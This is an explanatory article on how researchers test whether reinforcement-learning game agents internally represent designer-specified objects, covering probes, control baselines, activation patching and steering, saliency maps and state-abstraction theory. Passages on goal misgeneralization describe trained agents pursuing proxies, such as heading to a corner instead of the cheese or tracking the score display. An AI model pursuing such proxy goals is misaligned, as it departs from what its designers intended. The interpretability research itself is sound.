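# Do trained game-playing agents represent the objects their designers think matter?

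## What does it mean for an agent to represent an object?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, without showing the agent the right move. Researchers often use games to test these methods because a computer can play them millions of times and the score provides a reward.

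Games are also useful for studying what goes on inside a trained agent, because their designers have already specified what they contain. Pong has a ball and two paddles, and a maze game might have walls, doors and keys. An agent that learns from the screen isn't given this description. It may learn internal variables that match the designers' objects, or different ones that win just as many points, and we can't tell which from good play alone.

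### Learning from a screen and a score

At every step the agent receives an observation, which in a video game is usually the current screen, and chooses an action, such as pushing the joystick left. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it has observed to what it does. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the quantity to estimate, the return, as

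Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and about 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the shorter route has the higher value.

The game also has a state, the full set of facts that determines what can happen next, and the observation may show only part of it. For example, an agent in a maze could see the same view of a door from many spots, each with a different best move.

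Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play seven Atari 2600 games. The network received the screen, the change in score, a signal that the game was over and the set of possible actions. It had no access to the internal state of the emulator, the software that imitates the console. During training, the researchers set every gain in score to +1 and every loss to −1, so the size of a gain or loss made no difference.

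That network takes the four latest frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and passes them through two layers of small image filters and then a layer of 256 units. It outputs a predicted return for each action. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The weights are fixed after training, so only the activations change from screen to screen. Since each unit contributes one number, each screen corresponds to a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space. Anything in the agent that corresponds to a ball must be in this space, perhaps as one unit's activation or as a direction across many units.

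Mnih and colleagues' agent is model-free, meaning that it learns from experience which actions lead to reward, without estimating how the game works. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the distinction between model-free and model-based methods as the first fundamental one in the field. A model-based agent uses a model of its surroundings. If it has to learn that model, the result is a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action so that the agent can plan or practise on the predictions. Many world models compress each screen into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learn by redrawing the screen from that list. Only the reward shapes a model-free agent's activations. Redrawing the screen, as *TaskSense* (2026) points out, encourages the latent state to keep information from the whole image, whether or not that information matters for control.

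### The programmer's list

An Atari game keeps its running state in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used source code and annotated reconstructions of it to work out what those bytes mean in 22 games, and labelled 308 variables in total. Pong has six: one for the player's paddle, two for the ball, one for the opponent's paddle and two for scores and the like. Breakout has 35, mostly to record which bricks remain. The designer's variables are variables like these, which a game's builders use to describe its state.

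The agent receives none of the designers' labels for objects. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software usually used for this research. By default, the software gives the agent a grid of 160 by 210 pixels and, typically, the difference in score since the last frame. When the agent wins a point in Pong, it receives the number 1, with no indication that a ball was involved. An agent that learns to track the ball does so because tracking it raised its score, and tracking any other quantity that raised the score as much would have worked equally well.

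### Four things "represents" can mean

An agent might be trained on small mazes seen from above. Each maze has walls, one or two doors, a flower bed and a key, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when it touches the key. After training, it reaches the key quickly in nearly every maze. People who say this agent represents the key can mean at least four things, each a stronger claim than the last.

They may mean that the key's position is decodable: a probe, a small model trained for the purpose, can predict the position from the agent's activations on fresh screens. This is a low bar. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information that an internal state R carries about a feature z as a drop in uncertainty, which one can write as

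I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about where the key is and H(z|R) is whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the activations. By that measure the raw pixels already carry the key's position, before the agent has computed anything. Researchers therefore tend to restrict the probe, often to a simple weighted sum of activations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the parallel from biology: the signals leaving the eye's retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could get it out. "Decodable" always means decodable by a certain kind of probe.

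A stronger claim is that the agent's behaviour depends on the variable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is present from information that later computation uses. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects. The test for the key agent is to leave the screen unchanged and overwrite the relevant activations with those for a key in the opposite corner. If the agent walks to that corner, it was relying on those activations. If it only starts bumping into walls, the change has broken something and the test is inconclusive. Yetman makes the same point with a paper map of Toronto. Someone who mops up milk with the map is not using its information about the streets,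 but someone who steers by it is.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports a real experiment similar to this one, on a network that looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers replaced some activations halfway through the network with activations from a different maze. The network's behaviour stayed roughly the same when the second maze had its cheese at the same coordinates, but changed significantly when the cheese was elsewhere.

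In a third sense, an agent represents an object only if one can change its variable for that object without changing its other variables. A variable may steer behaviour and still not meet this condition. In the key agent, one would need to be able to shift the key's represented position to the left without also shifting the door's or the agent's own. Good performance does not guarantee this. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull and found radically different internal organisation. They call functions "entangled" when they interfere with each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background.

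Judging separateness one neuron at a time would be a mistake, though. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rotating perpendicular directions in activation space can leave each neuron responding to several unrelated things while the directions remain perpendicular. The key's position could be spread across all the neurons in a layer and still be adjustable on its own by changing the activations along the right direction.

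The most demanding meaning is that the variable still tracks the key in situations unlike training. Suppose every training level had its key in the top right corner. H(z) would be zero because the key's position never varies, and no training screen could distinguish an agent that heads for keys from one that heads for the corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this situation with cheese in place of a key. When they moved the cheese, the trained agent ignored it and went to the corner. Such tests have no natural end, because a key can appear in a new place, colour or shape, and at some point people would disagree about whether it was still a key. A claim that a variable tracks the key in this sense therefore means little unless it specifies the change under which the tracking holds.

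Baker and colleagues draw the lines differently. They distinguish three levels (information, usability and actual use) and deny that the later ones are more correct, because different research projects need different notions. They also point out that the weakest notion, information, cannot account for error. For example, a brain region might respond both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the region is a faultless detector of "face or outlet". Its response to an outlet counts as a mistake only once somebody has specified what the region is for.

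The same goes for an agent meant to collect keys that also chases yellow gems. Its designer will call this an error about keys, but someone who looks only at its training could call it a correct response to yellow things, since the reward required nothing more.

### How a learned variable can differ from the designer's

There are five ways for the two lists to come apart, and real systems supply a case of each.

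- The variable can be missing. The image-compressing part of *World Models* (2018), an early system of this type, failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in a driving game.
- It can be recoded. A network trained on the board game Othello stores discs as "mine" and "yours" where people say "black" and "white"; in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes scored about 75% on colour and up to 99.5% on ownership.
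- A stand-in can replace it, meaning something that goes together with the intended object during training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent that trounces its opponent but cannot return the ball once the opponent's paddle is hidden.
- It can be mixed with other variables. In a game with three keys and a gem, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found the same groups of units responding to all four, with the level of activation telling them apart.
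- It can be additional to anything on the designer's list. The same *World Models* system that lost the road tiles faithfully redrew the brick pattern on the side walls of a shooting game.

Recoding is the mildest of these because it loses no information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) gives the conversion for Othello, where black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white is "mine" on even-numbered moves. A recoded variable can look like a missing one. A researcher who probed only for colour would have seen 75% accuracy and might well have concluded that the network had half learned the board.

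### Why the difference matters for goals

Someone who wants an agent to fetch a key means the key itself, rather than a patch of yellow pixels or a rising score, but the agent receives only pixels and scores.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks that had learned to predict reward from Atari screens. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network's predictions depended most consistently on the score display. The network only needed to detect that the digits had changed, not read them, and its predictions became noisy when the researchers removed the display. An agent trained to maximize the reward predicted by that network would have a goal about a few pixels at the edge of the screen.

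Rewarding an agent for reaching the right object does not ensure that it represents that object, either. Langosco and colleagues' reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the cheese. They conclude that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it.

One could instead try to state the goal in the agent's own variables, which requires first finding what corresponds to the key among them, a problem known as ontology identification. If the agent encodes the key differently than the designer does, the goal has to be translated into the agent's encoding. If the agent uses the corner as a stand-in for the key, the translated goal will send it to the corner. If a single variable mixes the key with the gem, the goal may end up including the gem too. If the agent doesn't represent the key at all,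 it has no variable in which to state the goal.

Missing variables are a particular worry for anything the original reward left out. Baker and colleagues describe a rat that has no use for the texture of a maze's walls until the task changes and it needs a place to climb out. Similarly, the flower bed in the imagined maze never affected the agent's reward, so training gave the agent no reason to keep track of it. An owner who later wants the flowers spared may find that the agent has no variable for them.

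## How can we find out what an agent represents?

The easiest way to check whether an agent represents the flower bed, or anything else on the designer's list, is to train a probe to predict that variable from the agent's activations. Training the probe takes minutes, and most of the work is working out what a good or bad score means.

### Fitting a probe

Take a Pong agent and the height of the ball. A researcher lets the agent play and at every step saves the activations of one layer, together with the ball's true height from the game's memory. The network stays frozen from then on, so fitting the probe can't teach it anything about the ball. If a is the list of activations on one frame, a linear probe predicts

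ẑ = w·a + b

and fitting it means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make

Σⱼ (w·aⱼ + b − zⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

as small as possible, where zⱼ is the true height on frame j. The first part adds up the squared errors. The second part penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. With the penalty the method is ridge regression, and with λ = 0 it is ordinary least squares.

Researchers then test the probe on frames not used to train it. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a random split would leave near-copies of the test frames in the training set. It is safer to hold back whole episodes, meaning games from start to finish. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) fitted their probes on 80% of 1,000 episodes and tested them on the rest. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*,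 Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and took their test episodes from a separate set of levels.

For a quantity such as height, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σⱼ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² / Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average height. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. On new data R² can be negative, because a badly fitted probe can do worse than the average.

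Categories need a different score. If a gem appears on 5% of screens, a probe that always answers "no gem" is right 95% of the time and useless. F1 avoids this by combining precision P, the share of the probe's "gem" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of actual gems that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low, and a probe that never answers "gem" scores 0 for gems. Researchers often average F1 over all the categories. Bush and colleagues did so because their agent never steps onto most squares of a Sokoban board.

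### What the score has to beat

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, asks whether 87.8% accuracy is high or low for a probe. We can't tell without something to compare it with.

Researchers can compare a probe's results on a trained network with its results on an untrained copy. A probe can often read objects from the untrained copy because random filters preserve much of the picture, so only the margin above this baseline is evidence that training contributed to the representation. Researchers can also compare the results with those of a probe on the raw screen. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found that a linear probe on the pixels of Breakout predicts the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99 but fails completely on the ball. Of the two, therefore, only the ball can be used to show that a network has computed anything.

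The probe may also have memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on a language network by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can only memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5, so memorisation could account for nearly all of its success. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0.

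Researchers can check a probe's result by training a control probe on shuffled labels. Because a ball's position changes smoothly, the fairest shuffle keeps each episode's labels in order but assigns them to a different episode. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this control for networks that track a hidden state through a sequence. On a task about odd and even counts, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is chance, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

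Hewitt and Liang's results support using linear probes, but Belinkov reports the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. In CartPole, a simulation of a cart with a pole balanced on it, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the true state with a nonlinear function that loses no information. Linear probes did poorly on the result, while nonlinear probes recovered the state perfectly. It makes sense to report both kinds of probe, and to give the linear result more weight when judging what the network can use, because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums.

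Even if a probe passes all of these controls, that doesn't show that the agent uses the variable. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where some property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, and probes still recovered the property. A probe might well find the flower bed in an agent even if tracking it never helped the agent.

### The Atari Annotated RAM Interface

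The standard tool for probing Atari agents is the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, the software through which Anand and colleagues released their 308 labels for 22 games. At every frame, it reads the labelled bytes from the console's memory. The labels fall into five categories: the position of whatever the player controls, the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, the positions of other things such as ghosts, displays such as the score and clock, and miscellaneous items such as the bricks in Breakout.

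Anand and colleagues used the labels to compare encoders, networks that compressed each screen into 256 numbers. They collected frames by pressing buttons at random, removed duplicates between training and test data, and dropped variables that hardly varied. Each probe was a linear classifier with 256 possible answers, one for each value a byte can take. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and used 5,000 more for validation and 10,000 for the test.

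Their own encoder did best among the self-supervised ones, which learn without labels. It learns by matching patches of one screen with the next screen and telling these pairs apart from pairs of unrelated moments. They also trained an encoder on the labels to get an upper bound. The table gives the mean F1 for each category and for all games.

| Variables | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | Best self-supervised encoder | Encoder trained on the labels |
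|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| What the player controls | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained network scores almost two thirds as high as the best self-supervised encoder, so an F1 of 0.5 on this benchmark is much less impressive than it sounds. Every encoder scores lowest on small objects. An encoder trained to reconstruct the screen scored 0.18 on them, no better than the untrained network, probably because a ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, repeated the test with 40%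 of each frame hidden, and small objects again had the lowest scores.

In Boxing, the screen shows two boxers and a clock. An encoder trained to recognise which moment follows which could do this from the clock alone, and it did. Its F1 was 0.79 for the clock, but only 0.04 for each boxer's vertical position and below 0.2 for each horizontal one. Another encoder, trained on the same game to predict the next screen's pixels, scored 0.27 for the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 for the boxers' coordinates.

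None of these encoders was learning to play, so we can't tell from these results what information a trained player keeps. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues report a first attempt at probing players, which they describe as preliminary. The mean F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames.

The labels also have flaws, because they are bytes in whatever format the game's programmer chose. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), who present a later tool for extracting objects from Atari games in *OCAtari*, point out that in Kangaroo the player's position is split across several bytes, with the height stored as a category code. By their count, the interface supplies everything needed to play in only 16 of its 22 games. A low score on a byte that is hard to interpret may therefore result from how the game stores its data rather than from the encoder.

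### A good probe for the wrong variable

None of the controls catches a probe that has found something which merely moves with its target. Suppose that in Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights correlate at r = 0.99, and that an agent's activations contain the paddle's height and nothing whatever about the ball. Measure both heights from their averages, in standard deviations, and write z for the ball and u for the paddle. The best linear prediction of z from u is 0.99u, and its mean squared error is 1 − r² = 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. The variance of z is 1, so

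R² = 1 − 0.0199/1 ≈ 0.98

The probe looks like an excellent ball detector, and it will look just as good on new episodes because the paddle follows the ball there too. If the ball's height has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the typical error is under 6 pixels, which most people would attribute to noise. Such an agent is plausible, given the Pong player that can't return the ball once the opponent's paddle is hidden.

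One could train a probe to predict z − 0.99u, the part of the ball's position that the paddle's position doesn't explain. If the activations encode only the paddle's position, R² for this remainder is zero. But the remainder is only 2% of the ball's variance, so small errors in the labels could hide it. The better test is to change the game so that the ball and paddle move independently, run the original ball probe without retraining it, and see whether its predictions follow the ball or the paddle.

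### Changing the activations

A probe can succeed in reading a variable that the agent doesn't use, or fail to read one that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from activations that summarize the whole image, but replacing those activations there didn't change the network's answer. In the early layers, activations belonging to individual objects drove the answer, although probes for the count did badly there.

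Researchers edit activations in three main ways. Let v be a direction in activation space, of length 1.

- **Patching** copies in the value from another run, as in the test with the key in the opposite corner: a′ = a + (v·a_source − v·a)v. One can also copy a whole layer. Patching allows the most exact prediction of what the agent should do.
- **Steering** adds a chosen amount: a′ = a + αv. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction can control it, though the agent may not ordinarily rely on it.
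- **Ablation** removes the value: a′ = a − (v·a)v. If the agent then fails at exactly the things that need the key, it probably needed that direction.

Even if an agent still plays well after one direction is ablated, it may have been using the key's position, because the network may hold a second copy in another direction. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". To check for a second copy, researchers can fit a new probe to the ablated activations and see whether it still recovers the key's position.

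Any large enough edit to an agent's activations changes what it does, so these experiments also need a control. Bush and colleagues built 200 Sokoban levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. To make it take the long route, they added the directions their probes had learned for "the agent will never step here" to its activations for squares on the short route. They also added a direction that pointed it onto the long route. In the last layer this worked in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random directions of about the same size, though the random rate varied enormously between sets of directions. The gap was smaller in a similar experiment on the first layer, where the researchers tried to reroute a box. There the probes' directions worked in 56.2% of attempts and random ones in 31.5%. Zhang's steering of world models lacks this control, which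 weakens the finding that stronger edits changed the predictions more.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares equal-sized groups of features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the network's output flipped the output much more often than ablating random ones. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the network's behaviour.

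### Why the probe's penalty matters

How can a probe read a variable accurately and still point in a useless direction? Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace part of the problem to the λ in the ridge formula. They split activation space into perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation. The probe's weight on each is then

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

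where cov is the covariance between activations in that direction and the target, σ² is the variance along it, and n is the number of frames.

Suppose there are 10,000 frames and the target has variance 1. In a direction the network uses, the activations have standard deviation σ = 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, so without a ridge penalty (λ = 0) the probe's weight is 0.5. In a direction where activations barely vary, σ = 0.001, and chance produces a covariance of about 0.00001. Dividing by σ² = 0.000001 gives a weight of 10, twenty times the weight on the direction the network uses. This barely reduces the probe's accuracy, because the activations are so small that even a weight of 10 adds almost nothing to the prediction. But an edit along the probe's weights goes almost entirely into the low-variance direction, where it has no effect. With λ = 100, the weight on that direction drops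 to about 0.001, while the weight on the direction the network uses stays near 0.5.

Emneby and colleagues found this pattern when they probed a language model, Llama-2-7B, for people's years of birth. They copied one person's value into the activations for another person, then measured the squared error between the model's answer and the first person's decade of birth. With the unpenalised probe the error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. With a ridge probe it was 7.1, although that probe predicted birth years less accurately. An edit may therefore fail because of the probe, and they recommend choosing the ridge penalty, λ, by how well edits work.

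### Staying within the normal range

An edit to a network's activations can also produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the network's normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how ordinary patching can leave that range, and reports such departures with three common methods. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and these pathways can produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. How often this happens is unsettled, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work on both sides.

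A practical safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ records how they vary together. The cut-off has to suit the size of the layer, since with 256 independent units an ordinary activation already has a D of about 16.

The Pong example has both problems. If we patch in a new ball height but leave the paddle's height unchanged, we create a combination the agent has hardly ever encountered. If we change both, the activations stay normal, but we can't tell which height the agent uses.

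### Changing the weights or the game

Edits to a network's weights are less precise, because they affect every screen at once. They can show that a part of the network is needed, but not what it represents at a given moment. Belinkov describes a study of language networks in which researchers randomised the weights of chosen layers before retraining. The layers where probes did best were not reliably the ones that mattered most for learning the same task.

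A researcher can change the game without altering the network, for example by moving a key, letting the game redraw the screen and watching what the agent does. This gives the most direct evidence about what behaviour depends on, and it uses only screens the game can produce. It doesn't show where the network represents the key's position, though, and a change may alter more than intended. Moving the key also changes the length of the route, so an agent that slows down may be responding to the key's position or to the longer route.

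### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the screen by how much each region affects the agent's output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others blur a patch, or paint over an object with the background colour, and measure how the output changes. In networks with an attention mechanism, which weighs parts of the input against each other, researchers can plot the weights. A highlighted ball may suggest that the agent represents the ball, but it does not prove it.

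Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps on game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experiment. They then tested three claims of their own by changing the games.

The first was about Breakout, where players can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The tunnel lit up on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The tunnel grew fainter on the map when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Its brightness depended on its position on the screen, so the map was not evidence that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel.

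In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then collected less reward, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map had identified something the agent depended on, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or when depending on it would do harm.

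Tests did not support the last claim, that enemies light up as they approach, though it had seemed obvious to anyone watching. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies by hand had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but shouldn't be used to confirm them. They tested one kind of agent in two games, but the objection is general, because a map shows which parts of the screen the agent's output is sensitive to, and each part can contain many variables. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs maps with the kind of test Atrey and colleagues asked for. It examines how Breakout agents' attention to different objects relates to how well they cope when the game changes.

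### Matching the method to the claim

A probe is enough to show that the key's position is decodable from the agent's activations, if it performs much better than its controls on unseen episodes. Showing that the agent's behaviour depends on that variable requires editing the activations and comparing the effects with those of random edits of the same size. Changing the game can show that the agent responds to the key, but not that it does so through the variable the probe found.

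Distributed alignment search, a form of patching that Grant and colleagues describe, is the closest fit for testing the claim that the key's variable can change on its own. It searches for a transformation of activation space that gives each of the designer's variables its own block of coordinates and puts everything else in a last block. Researchers then swap only the key's block between two runs and count how often the agent acts as it should if the key had moved and the door had not. They have to limit how flexible the transformation can be, because Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear transformation could match any set of variables to a network. A match would then be weak evidence that the agent represents those variables.

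Changing the game is the only way to test whether a variable still tracks the key in unfamiliar situations, and it is most informative when combined with a probe. If the key was in the top right corner of every training level, a researcher can freeze the agent's weights, create levels with the key in different places, fit a probe on some of them and test it on the others. If the probe locates the key but the agent runs to the empty corner, the key's position is in the agent's activations, but the agent isn't using it to choose where to go. If no probe does better than it would on an untrained network, there is no sign that training gave the agent a variable for the key.

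## Why would training produce the designer's objects, or fail to?

An agent earns reward for what it does, so reward can favour one internal variable over another only if the two lead to different actions. We can therefore work out, without inspecting its network, which of the designer's variables an agent does not need. The answer depends on whether the agent must produce only a good move, a value for every move, or a prediction of what comes next.

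### How much a perfect player can forget

Theorists usually describe a game as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A state abstraction sorts the states into groups, and an agent that relies on it treats all the states in a group alike. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified abstractions by what they preserve. The same researchers list five types in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, four of which matter here:

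- An abstraction preserves the model if two states share a group only when every action gives both the same reward and the same chance of landing in each group. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives this type's other name, bisimulation.
- It preserves the optimal action values if states in a group agree on Q\*(s, a) for every action a. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards.
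- It preserves the best action and its value if states in a group agree on those two things, whatever the other actions are worth.
- It preserves only the best action if states in a group agree on what to do.

For example, an agent might move left or right along a corridor of five cells. It stays put if it walks into a wall, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which is at the left end in some episodes and at the right end in others. The corridor is red or blue, and the colour affects nothing. Five positions, two goal locations and two colours give 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. The agent has already reached the goal in four of them, and still has to act in the other 16.

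Preserving the action values takes 8 groups, because colour is the only thing the agent can ignore. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the goal on the right, a step to the right is worth 0.73 from the first cell, 0.81 from the second, 0.9 from the third and 1 from the fourth, so the agent has to distinguish all four cells. Preserving only the best action takes 2 groups, since the agent should always move toward the goal. A perfect policy can therefore ignore the agent's own position but not the goal's, because here knowing the best action is equivalent to knowing which end the goal is at.

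If the goal can be in any of the five cells, a perfect policy only needs to distinguish states where the goal is to the agent's left from states where it is to the agent's right. It doesn't need the exact position of the goal or the agent.

| What the groups must preserve | Groups, goal at either end | Groups, goal in any cell | What is left when the goal can be in any cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16 | 40 | Both positions and the colour |
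| The model | 8 | 20 | Both positions |
| The value of every action | 8 | 14 | Direction and distance to the goal, and whether there is a wall right behind the agent |
| The best action and its value | 8 | 8 | Direction and distance to the goal |
| The best action | 2 | 2 | Direction to the goal |

The wall matters for the action values because bumping into it leaves the agent where it was, which sets it back less than a step away from the goal. Mnih and colleagues' Atari network outputs a value for each action, so it would need the 14 groups for its values to be exact, while two could be enough for a network that outputs only a move.

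Even when an agent keeps all the information about position, nothing here favours storing it the designer's way. In the version with the goal at either end, "agent in cell 2, goal at the right end" and "goal three steps to the right" describe the same group. The designer's list contains two positions, but an agent could store a direction and a distance instead.

These counts are minimums. A network may keep more, and may need to while it is learning, even if it could discard the extra information once trained. Walsh and colleagues report that planning or learning with groups that preserve only the best action can give a suboptimal policy, whereas planning with any of the other types gives an optimal one. Their example is a grid world whose four variables are two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour carries a larger penalty for some colours than for others, but the best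 policy never changes it. The action values therefore depend on both coordinates and the colour, the best action's value depends on both coordinates, and the best action depends on only one coordinate. An agent that planned with only that coordinate got a suboptimal policy.

### Planning without recognisable objects

If an agent uses its world model only to compare the values of different plans, the model can be wrong about nearly everything else. It may therefore not need to represent objects, as it might if it had to predict what happens to them.

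Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. When an agent plans, it repeatedly updates its estimate v of how good each state is:

𝒯π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that policy π picks in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over both. A learned model has its own version of this update, 𝒯̃π, which uses the model's rewards and predictions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

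𝒯π v = 𝒯̃π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Suppose an agent opens a door and finds a room with a key half the time and an empty room the other half. Let v be 1 for the room with the key, 0 for the empty room and 0.5 for the passage outside. A model that predicts the agent will always end up back in the passage is wrong every time and contains no key, but it gives the correct average v of 0.5, so it is value equivalent to the real environment for this v. The model stops being value equivalent once 𝒱 includes a second function, such as the square of v, because the true average of the squares is 0.5 and the model's is 0.25.

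Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true one is left. They also bound how quickly the set shrinks. In an environment with 20 states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 760 free numbers. Requiring a model to be right about both actions for five independent functions can still leave up to 600 of those numbers free, and requiring it for ten can leave up to 400. The bound reaches zero only with 20 functions, as many as there are states.

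An agent with limited capacity may do better with the less accurate model. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict the next state on three tasks, which were a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a cart balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models largely outperformed the others, and on the first two tasks the gap was widest when the models had to be small. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the advantage as the ability to ignore parts of the environment that are unrelated to the task, which classical methods might waste effort on.

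All of this assumes that the agent already has the state. Grimm and colleagues leave open what state representation an agent would build if it learned by value equivalence from raw observations, although they interpret MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, as an application of the principle.

### Theorems that push the other way

So far the agent has had one task in one unchanging environment. Giving it more tasks or a changing environment forces it to learn more structure, and several recent theorems quantify how much.

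Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes. They model the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on its causes. A change can fix a variable or shift its value, as when someone moves an object. The agent knows which change has occurred, and its expected reward must stay within δ of the best possible after any change to any variable, or any random mixture of these. They also assume that the agent's decision affects its reward without altering the environment, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

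Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, anyone who can query the agent's policy can reconstruct the causal network of all the variables that influence the reward. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0, but for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ and weak causal links may be missing.

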